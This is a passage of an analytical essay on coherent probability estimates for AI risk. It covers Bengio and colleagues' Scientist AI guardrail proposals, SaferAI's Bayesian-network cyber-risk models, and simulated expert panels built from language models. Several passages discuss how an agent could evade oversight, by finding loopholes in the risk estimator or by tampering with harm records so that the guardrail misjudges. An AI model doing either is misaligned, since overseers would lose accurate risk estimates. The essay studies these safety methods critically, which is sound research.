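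Allowing conditions with zero probability also makes some inferences weaker. In an ordinary count, if all A-cases are B and all B-cases are C, then all A-cases are C. But Gilio and colleagues show that P(B|A) = 1 and P(C|B) = 1 are compatible with any value of P(C|A), including zero. This happens when A has zero probability given B, because every A-case can then be an exception to "if B, then C" without lowering P(C|B). If A instead had a probability of one in a million given B, and every A-case were still an exception, P(C|B) would be slightly below 1, but a model that answers in whole percentages would still report it as 100%.

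## The view that models should be trained to give probabilities that fit together

When a model's estimates contradict each other, an analyst can discard some of them or adjust them afterwards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to prevent such contradictions by training a model whose answers all come from one probability distribution. Such a model couldn't give theft and attack a probability of 0.03 when asked in two steps and 0.05 when asked in one. Bengio's organization, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. One use would be to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, so that a surrounding program can block the action if the estimate is too high.

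### Harm when nobody knows the true theory

The probability that an action causes harm depends on how the world works, and the evidence usually fits more than one theory of how it works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' probabilities of harm, the others can outweigh the one who is right. Using the highest probability guarantees a figure at least as high as the true one, but one needlessly alarmed member can then block everything. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

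A theory here is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action in each context. Its plausibility is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability (the one it had before any data) times the probability it gave to the data that arrived. Suppose three theories about a release are left, with these invented numbers:

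| Theory | Posterior, w | Probability of harm, h | w × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0015 | 0.00135 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Averaging over the theories applies the law of total probability, with each theory as a case. The average is 0.00425, but if theory C is true, the real risk is 47 times that.

### A bound for independent data

In the simplest case, every observation is an independent draw from the true theory. The list of theories may be infinite but must be countable, each must be a different distribution, and the true one must have a prior above zero. Under these conditions, a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that the posterior of the true theory tends to 1. From some number of observations, N, onward, it is higher than any other theory's posterior.

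A bound on harm follows in two steps. Let t be the true theory, and let c be the theory with the largest product w × h. By the choice of c,

w(c)h(c) ≥ w(t)h(t).

After N observations, w(t) is at least as large as w(c), so

w(t)h(c) ≥ w(c)h(c) ≥ w(t)h(t).

Dividing by w(t) gives h(c) ≥ h(t), so the probability of harm under the cautious theory c is at least the true probability. In the table, c is theory C, and the bound is 0.2.

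The theorem guarantees that N exists but doesn't give its size, and the rule can fail before N. If theory A's probability of harm were 0.01 instead of 0.0015, its product would be 0.009, the largest of the three. The rule would then select A and give a "bound" of 0.01, which is far too low if C is true.

The more the theories' predictions differ, the sooner the true theory becomes more probable than its rivals. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the odds for the true theory against a rival grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation. That amount is the relative entropy between the two theories, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is tiny for rare harms. Suppose harm happens in 0.2% of cases, and a rival theory that agrees with the truth on everything else puts it at 0.1%. If the two theories start out equally probable, the odds for the true one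 typically reach 100 to 1 only after about 12,000 observations, which is more than the number of comparable model releases anyone has to learn from.

Requiring the true theory to be on the list is a strong condition, and the paper's appendix gives an example of what happens without it. A coin is fair, but the only theories given any prior probability are that it favors heads and that it favors tails by the same amount. If the two theories put heads at 0.9 and 0.1, each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of the heads theory by nine, so a surplus of three heads turns even odds into 729 to 1. Over many flips, the surplus becomes arbitrarily large in both directions, so the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

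The paper replies that the true theory can be replaced in the theorem by the theories closest to it in relative entropy, and that the posterior then concentrates on them as a group. This restores the convergence, but I don't think it restores the bound on harm, because a theory can be the best available predictor of ordinary observations and still be badly wrong about harm.

### When the data depend on earlier actions

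An agent's observations aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. As a result, it may never come to favor the true theory. In another of the paper's examples, two theories differ only about the first observation. If that observation happens to favor the false theory, no later data can correct the mistake.

Even so, the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall very far. Let W be 1 divided by that posterior. Each new observation z multiplies W by m(z)/t(z), where t(z) is the probability the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by their posteriors. Since z occurs with probability t(z), the expected multiplier is the sum of t(z) × m(z)/t(z) over the possible observations. This is the sum of m(z), which is at most 1, so W does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), a positive quantity that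 does not grow on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

If the truth had a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the floor on w(t) is 0.005. The true risk is w(t)h(t)/w(t). It can't exceed the largest w × h in the table divided by the floor, which is 0.002/0.005 = 0.4. With a prior of 0.01, the same formula gives 4, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

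Bengio and colleagues get a tighter bound from a shortlist of theories. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory is on the shortlist whenever its posterior is above its floor. The highest probability of harm given by any theory on the shortlist is then at least the true probability, and with probability at least 1 − δ this holds at every step and for every action. With α at 0.004, all three theories in the table stay on the shortlist and the bound is 0.2. Raising α to 0.05 removes theory C and lowers the bound to 0.01, but the guarantee then requires a δ above 0.5, which allows the bound to fail more than half the time.

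An analyst doesn't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior. If the list contains millions of theories, a safe α has to be tiny, and almost any alarming theory can then block an action. The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior to the agent.

### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these rules on a toy problem with ten possible actions. Each action has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and there is one hidden list of the same length. An action's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a one, and each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the device explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best action, so the highest-reward actions are also dangerous. The agent has up to 25 turns. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible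 hidden lists as equally likely and updates after each reward. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk of explosion is above a set limit.

Across 10,000 episodes per setting, a "cheating" guardrail, which used the true theory, had almost no explosions at strict limits but many at a limit of 0.1. The result at 0.1 is not very surprising, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A guardrail that used the plain average over theories had no explosions at strict limits and frequent ones at looser limits, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating one.

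The shortlist guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent, while with α near 0, it blocked almost everything and earned little reward. At middling values it performed similarly to the plain average, sometimes better on both explosions and reward and sometimes worse on both. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold in this experiment, was about as cautious as the shortlist with a low α. The experiment shows the trade-off between caution and reward, but gives no clear reason to prefer the pessimistic search to plain averaging.

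Another run, without any blocking, measured how often the shortlist's estimate was at least the true risk. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. For larger α, the observed frequency was well above the guarantee. But for actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, and the high overall frequency came from the less dangerous actions.

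A computer can calculate every posterior exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for theories of the real world, and the bounds hold only for exact posteriors. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the posteriors, but they leave open how to correct for its errors. They also warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

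*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the properties such a network would need. Its Predictor takes a statement and a context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true in that context. The training data distinguish what someone claimed from what is true. If a security firm's blog reports that hackers are trying to steal a developer's weights, the data record only that the blog made the claim. Whether the claim is true is a latent variable that the Predictor has to infer.

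The Predictor can answer a question in one pass through the network, which the authors expect to be fast but "potentially incoherent". It can also average over explanations. A second model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities and the probability of the answer given them. Suppose the question is whether a release leads to theft, and the Explainer proposes the blog's claim. If the Predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.2, and gives theft a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, the average is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current models already give the same probability both ways, which it equates with satisfying the law of total probability.

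The Explainer can also propose a structure, such as a chain, for breaking a joint probability into conditional ones. In the running example, the Predictor would draw truth values for theft and attack. The average would also include futures off the path, where the risk is 0.001, and would approach the total of 0.00247 over many draws.

Estimates of rare harms are noisy when there are few draws, though. Theft and attack occur together in only 3% of draws, so 54% of the time a set of 20 draws won't include that combination, and the estimate will be 0.001. A single draw that includes it raises the estimate to 0.00345. An Explainer that proposes the right statements doesn't remove this noise, because the truth values still come from sampling.

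The paper predicts that explanations will improve accuracy as well as coherence. For example, a good proof sketch of a mathematical conjecture can justify more confidence than a network's immediate guess.

### What the training objective requires

The design needs a training objective, J, that is zero if the Predictor gives the exact posterior for every query and above zero otherwise. The posterior is a single distribution, so if J is zero, the Predictor is coherent. Suppose the Predictor gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05 as above, but answers 0.04 when asked directly about theft. These four answers violate the law of total probability, which the posterior satisfies, so at least one of them is wrong and J is above zero.

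Bengio and colleagues use this to answer the worry that a model could give a plausible explanation for a falsely reassuring answer. If the explanation doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent, and the training objective penalizes that. The argument is weaker if the whole explanation is wrong but internally consistent, because the objective then penalizes only its mismatch with the posterior. Bengio and colleagues also concede that knowledge the model can't put into words might never appear in an explanation.

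How strongly training discourages an error depends on the formula for J, which the paper does not specify. Suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.0015 to a harm whose posterior probability is 0.02, and 0.5 to an everyday event whose posterior probability is 0.6. Squared error penalizes the everyday mistake 29 times as heavily as the mistake about harm (0.01 against 0.00034), but relative entropy penalizes the mistake about harm more (0.033 against 0.020). The paper requires training to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight, but leaves the size of that share to the designer.

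The Predictor's training must also not depend on the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then makes his prediction come true by throwing the game. In the proposed training, the Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, and no score depends on what happens after someone uses its answers. It can still estimate the effects of its answers when asked.

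Even a perfect match to the posterior doesn't guarantee that the truth is among the possibilities considered. The 2026 paper assumes that at least one correct causal model is. It defends this assumption by noting that its models can use natural language, mathematics and programs of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. But an expressible, correct model may still have a low posterior probability after a finite amount of data. The paper accepts that its theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

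### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, a surrounding program asks the Predictor for the probability of harm if the program releases the answer and the probability of harm if it withholds it. Both are interventional probabilities, written P(y|do(x)), meaning the probability of y if someone makes x happen rather than just observing it. The program converts each to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount.

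In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. In the running example, a rise in risk from 0.001 to 0.00247 increases the log-odds by about 0.9. A rise from one in a million to 2.47 in a million increases them by almost the same amount, so the rule depends on relative changes in risk, even when the absolute change is tiny.

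This guardrail uses the Predictor's average over explanations, so it resembles the plain-average guardrail in the bandit experiment. Because it doesn't search for a cautious theory, the 2024 bounds don't apply to it. With the three theories in the table, it would use 0.00425 rather than 0.2.

A limit on each release also does not limit the total. If each of 50 releases raised the log-odds by just under 0.1, and the increases added up, a risk of 0.1% would grow to almost 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat safety over the whole deployment as a separate assumption. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but a designer would first have to establish how the increases combine.

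### When training stops short of the optimum

The Predictor would be coherent at J = 0, but no finite network will reach that ideal. The paper acknowledges that, in practice, the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent distribution over all its statements. Its claims about accuracy concern what happens as data and computing power grow. For instance, it proves that queries on which the Predictor is confident but the posterior is not become vanishingly rare. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will receive. The result also allows severe overconfidence on unusual queries, such as questions about unprecedented disasters.

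They recommend a safety margin for decisions. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.005, an estimate below 0.005 is enough to conclude that the posterior risk is below 1%. If the error could be 0.02, no estimate is low enough. They leave measuring this error to future work.

Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose coordinated errors let a harmful plan past the guardrail. It considers groups of Predictors with similar values of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

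The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgments for each. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is this small almost entirely because the example does assume it. If one misunderstanding about mental illness causes all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as one in 100.

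The authors argue that such a misunderstanding would be rare because it would conflict with other things the Predictor has learned, and that nothing in training would favor it. But C and R can't be calculated directly. Finding dangerous Predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which are what an analyst has to worry about when relying on a single figure such as P(M|D,T).

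### What counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designers to define the harmful event, which must be done before the Predictor can estimate its probability. The paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand a system optimizing against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that the definition can be imperfect because nothing in training pushes the Predictor to exploit it. The Predictor can also handle an ambiguous definition by weighting the risk under each reading by the probability of that reading. For example, "damage above $1 billion" might have a 70% chance of meaning direct losses only and a 30% chance of including lost business. If the risk is 0.002 under the first reading and 0.01 under the second, the combined estimate is 0.0044.

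Data about harm can mislead in a way that more data won't fix. The 2024 paper considers two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when someone records it. They make the same predictions as long as the records are right. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data favor the second theory, under which the tampering did no harm. The paper proposes keeping α small enough that both theories stay on the shortlist. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

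### What exists so far

The 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor and no experiments. It sets requirements for converting the training data and for the objective, but gives no complete algorithm for the conversion and no specific formula for the objective. The published support from this group consists of theorems, informal arguments and the bandit experiment, and LawZero agrees that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The full design would not start from an existing language model, but the paper suggests fine-tuning one with the proposed objective and converted data as an early test of whether the approach improves safety and the accuracy of reasoning. Ordinary reasoning models would be a demanding comparison, since Filbry and colleagues find that these models already compute some posteriors exactly without such training.

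## The view that a separate risk model should do the chaining

Nobody has yet built a language model whose answers all come from one probability distribution, but an analyst can get coherent estimates today by using an explicit risk model to combine the language model's answers. The language model answers one narrow question at a time, such as how likely an attack is given a release and a theft, and the risk model does all the multiplying and adding. The research organization SaferAI has applied this method to cyberattacks, using language models in place of some of the human experts.

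### What a Bayesian network guarantees

The explicit model is usually a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the running example, after release D, arrows could run from theft to attack and from both of these to damage. The tables need seven numbers: one for theft (0.1), two for an attack with and without theft (0.3 and, say, 0.01), and four for damage under each combination of theft and attack. The three links supply only one of the four damage probabilities, the 0.05, so the analyst has to ask for the others. If those are all 0.001, the network gives P(H|D) = 0.00247, as before.

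The network calculates the probability of each of the eight possible cases by multiplying one entry from each table. Theft, attack and damage together have a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0015, and theft and attack without damage have a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.0285. These add up to 0.03 because 0.05 and 0.95 add up to 1. Adding the cases of theft without attack brings the sum to 0.1 for the same reason, and adding the cases without theft brings it to 1. Any entries between 0 and 1 produce eight nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1, even if a language model picked the entries at random.

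A network therefore can't give the probability of both theft and attack as 0.03 by one route and 0.05 by another, as the AI model in the Dutch book example did. It avoids the contradiction because it takes only seven numbers, none of which is determined by the others. The AI model would still give 0.05 if someone asked it directly for the probability of both, but nobody does, so the inconsistency stays hidden.

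A coherent network can still have the wrong numbers or the wrong arrows. Leaving out an arrow amounts to assuming independence. Suppose an attack takes five steps. Half of all thieves are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.5, and the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average for each step is 0.3, so a network with no arrows between the steps gives the attack a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. The true probability is the average of 0.5⁵ and 0.1⁵, or 0.0156, which is more than six times as high. Adding skill as a variable with an arrow to every step would fix this, but the analyst would have to think of including it.

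### From a scenario to a risk figure

SaferAI's method has six steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets them out in general form, and a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies them.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers draw these from published lists, which allow 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones and favor those that have happened often or where AI should help most. The cyber study ended up with nine, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states.

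In the second step, the modeller splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the starting figures include 10 attackers making 200 attempts each. If 5% of attempts succeeded (an invented figure), there would be 100 successful attacks a year. If 30% of victims paid an average of $550,000, ransoms would total $16.5 million a year.

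The cyber study covers the probability of success in the most detail. It divides this probability into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. Every step in a scenario must succeed, but a step may have alternative techniques. If an attacker can try two independent techniques that work with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, the probability that at least one works is 0.2 + 0.3 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.44. If the attacker must pick one, the probability depends on the choice.

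Finer steps are easier to estimate and to match with test results, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out two drawbacks. An expert who judges a whole stage of an attack can allow for routes that no list of sub-steps includes. Experts who judge the sub-steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

Third, the researchers estimate a baseline for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They draw on incident reports and industry statistics, and a specialist reviews the result. To test the review process, they secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a test with one reviewer and three false estimates is limited evidence.

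The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The cyber study uses two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking exercises) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Neither covers social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the study estimates the steps that involve it by extrapolating from hacking ability.

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor at several levels of AI capability. The question is how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to succeed at a given step of the attack if a particular task is the hardest that system can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. After a group discussion, everyone answers again. The ransomware scenario alone had ten factors and five capability levels, which required 50 sets of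 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used language models for the other eight scenarios.

Finally, a program fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, then repeatedly draws a value for every factor and multiplies the values together. Each round of draws uses only one expert's answers. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers and a 2% success rate, and another expects 30 attackers and a 6% success rate. If each attacker makes one attempt, the experts expect 0.2 and 1.8 successes, for an average of 1. Averaging the factors first would give 20 × 4% = 0.8, because it ignores that the expert who expects more attackers also expects a higher success rate.

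### Where the network takes shortcuts

The cyber study's networks are less complete than the full network described above. Murray, Quarks and colleagues say their networks can estimate the probability of a successful attack but not, for example, the probability of success at one tactic given success at another.

They also ask for the probability of each step given only the step before it. They argue that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps, since an attack fails if any step fails. That doesn't follow in general, though it holds if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier steps add no information about the next step once the previous one is known. Suppose the skilled and unskilled thieves from the earlier example can succeed at one step's task after failing at another's. Success at the previous step is then some evidence of skill,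 but success at four steps is much stronger evidence. Multiplying probabilities conditioned only on the previous step gives 0.0106, about a third below the true 0.0156. Fixing the type of attacker and the AI system's benchmark score, as the study does, should remove part of this error.

Another shortcut is to ignore routes that nobody modelled. A network can include a "leak", the probability that the outcome happens for some unlisted reason, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the running example, this is like setting the three extra damage entries to zero, which lowers the answer from 0.00247 to the path probability of 0.0015.

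The model also treats the four main factors as independent for a given expert and capability level. In reality, more criminals would presumably try an attack that had become more likely to work. Jakub Krys, a co-author of the cyber study, concedes this in an online discussion of the study. He says statistical tools called copulas could link the factors, but experts would also have to guess the extra parameters these tools need. He is not convinced that asking experts for the total risk directly would be better, because they often interpret even narrow questions differently.

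### Simulated experts against human ones

In seven of the nine scenarios, modelled expected damage is above the baseline when attackers have the best AI systems of October 2025. It rises further if their AI systems can solve the hardest benchmark tasks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

One of their findings shows how a quirk in the inputs can produce a conclusion even when the calculation is sound. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. This was partly because the language model predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's. For quantities such as damage, the fitted distribution has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the limits.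 Suppose the baseline has a most likely damage of $100,000 and limits of $50,000 and $1 million, so the mean is about $242,000. If the language model raises the most likely value to $110,000 but gives limits of $80,000 and $140,000, the mean falls by more than half, to $110,000.

The researchers compared simulated and human experts on one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. The simulated panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) answering as five different characters, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defenses by attacking them. For factors that are probabilities, the simulated panel's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away.

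These percentages measure distance from human estimates, not from known true values. The paper's account of the result also doesn't specify whether they are percentage points or relative differences. If the human estimate is 0.3, a difference of 6 percentage points means 0.24 or 0.36, while a relative difference of 6% means 0.282 or 0.318. Both panels received the same baseline figures, so some agreement was likely. It would be useful to know how close a panel would have come to the human estimates by just repeating the baseline.

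On factors that are quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. If two such factors were each 70% lower, their product would be only 9% of the human figure. For the scenario as a whole, the humans' estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues conclude that the simulated results may systematically underestimate total risk. The gap could also reflect a real disagreement, since the language model's explanations expressed more doubt that success at hacking exercises carries over to real attacks.

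The simulated estimates also failed to rise steadily with capability. The prompt told the language model that the imagined AI system could solve the named task and every easier one, so a harder task should never have lowered the estimated help to the attacker, but for some factors it did. The researchers suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant each task seemed, or judged difficulty more accurately than they had when ranking the tasks. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have nudged them towards rising estimates. A Bayesian network doesn't catch this mistake, because each capability level has its own row in the table and the probabilities in one row don't limit those in another.

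### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi*, by Lorenz and Fritz, tests simulated panels more widely. They describe the number a panel has to estimate as a conditional rate over a space of assumptions. The analyst fixes assumptions such as the attacker's abilities and the target's defenses, then asks how often attacks that fit the description succeed. Changing any assumption gives a different rate. One row of a network's table contains this kind of conditional rate.

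Their procedure copies the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise. A language model plays five characters, who receive the same evidence and each give an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. A mediator, also a language model, summarizes the estimates and main arguments without saying who made them. The characters then answer again, and the panel's estimate is the mean or median of the final answers. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

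To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. They hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it, in a single round, from the other agents' rates and descriptions. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they asked for the Cybench scores from memory alone, errors were 13 to 19 points, so the models had not simply memorized the answers.

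The highest correlations, 0.95 to 0.97 on BountyBench, partly reflect differences between its three types of task. Agents do far better at fixing vulnerabilities than at finding them, so guessing the average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a type, the panels' correlation was 0.71. The panelists' plausible ranges were also too narrow to serve as confidence intervals, since they contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

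Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. The first was a pilot for SaferAI's method, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Two panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI systems of increasing ability, given a 25% chance without AI. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human panel's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

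The second was the ransomware study. Both models gave probabilities close to the human experts' estimates, but their counts were not close. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable imagined AI system, and the last column shows the product of the two counts.

| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
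| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would multiply the estimated number of attacks by 19, before accounting for their likelihood of success. The worry that simulated experts underestimate risk also may not apply to every model. Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower counts than the human experts, while Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones for the same scenario.

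The third study was a 2019 survey of 22 specialists on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The specialists gave a median and a 5-to-95% range for several periods and two levels of warming, and 14 of their responses were usable for the comparison. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human median, while Opus 4.1's was close to it, and the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The survey could have been in both models' training data, so any agreement with the specialists counts for less.

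Lorenz and Fritz also reran the GPT-5.1 panel with measurements made after the survey, and its medians fell by 11 to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The new measurements covered only two to five years, and each ice sheet's contribution over that time was within 0.2 mm of its earlier trend. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change was right. The rerun shows that an analyst can update a panel with little effort, but a drop of 237 mm seems like a lot to infer from such a short record.

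### Agreement, shared errors and missing outcomes

Critics can point out that agreeing with human experts doesn't make an estimate accurate. In the malware pilot, for example, the two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1, which was 5.0 points from one, must have been at least 11.6 points from the other. Lorenz and Fritz accept the criticism. They treat agreement only as supporting evidence and put more weight on the benchmarks, where they know the answers.

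The benchmark task is much easier than an analyst's, though. To estimate a hidden Cybench score, the panel could compare 19 other agents' scores, and one panelist reasoned that a model weaker than one agent and stronger than another should score somewhere in between. An analyst estimating the risk of a theft can't give the panel the outcomes of 19 similar thefts. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen, and AI estimates also differ most from those of human experts on distant extrapolations. Many of the probabilities in a model of AI risk require this kind of extrapolation.

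Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks. They also say that one of their ransomware models implies that once AI systems master BountyBench, attacks per criminal group should rise enough for security firms to notice. Checking for that rise would test one factor, but a clear result would be hard to get because AI systems and attack rates both keep changing.

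A second criticism is that five characters played by one language model are not five experts. Lorenz and Fritz's own figures support this. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between characters on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same character. After the mediator's summary, the difference between characters fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. A panel's final agreement therefore comes mostly from using the same model for every character.

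A question about ransoms shows how this can go wrong. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was meant to ask for the average among those who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five characters on each model started from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all victims. A network with a separate entry for whether the victim pays would multiply by 30% twice and get $49,500. One Opus 4.1 character started with the intended meaning and estimated $575,000, but lowered its estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. Once the researchers stated the condition explicitly, every character started within 6% of $550,000.

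The reply is to use several base models and measure uncertainty by first-round disagreement, especially between models. This would have flagged the attack counts, where GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's estimates are far apart. It would also have flagged the ransom question, but only through the spread within each panel, where one character's first estimate was about three times the others'. At the lowest capability level, the two models' first-round medians were almost the same ($180,000 and $175,000), because most characters on both had misread the question in the same way. Disagreement doesn't show which reading is right, and the researchers traced the problem to the wording by reading the models' reasoning.

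The hardest criticism to answer is that many conditional rates have no observable true value. Lorenz and Fritz reply that their tests can still expose an unreliable estimator, though they agree that passing the tests doesn't conclusively prove an estimator reliable. Defenders of risk modelling also appeal to the history of nuclear power. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online essay, the first large study of reactor accidents met intense criticism in 1975, and the American regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study's assumptions were explicit, so reviewers could criticise particular data sources and modelling choices. This is a good reason to write the model down, but a weaker reason to trust its first numbers, which sceptics say have no validated basis.

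### What practitioners regard as unsolved

In 2026, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these methods at a workshop. The resulting report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), openly acknowledges how much is missing, even though several people who worked on SaferAI's method helped write it.

One gap in most current models is that they assume factors are independent. According to the report, this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Five factors have 10 pairs that could be linked, and ten factors have 45. Estimating all those links may add more uncertainty than it removes, so some participants preferred simpler models.

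A related proposal by Jackson and others replaces the detailed attack chain with a Bayesian network of broader variables, including defenses, to judge whether a threat has crossed a limit set in advance. Such a network can need large probability tables, with 1,024 rows for a yes-or-no variable that depends directly on ten others. An ordinary network also can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other, because its arrows can't form a loop.

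Coverage is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a release is safe. A few scenarios can't include every route to harm, so the workshop report suggests that many current results are in effect lower bounds, like the path probability in the running example. Lower bounds can help a company decide which defense to strengthen first, but the report offers no accepted way to get an upper bound or decide when a set of scenarios is large enough.

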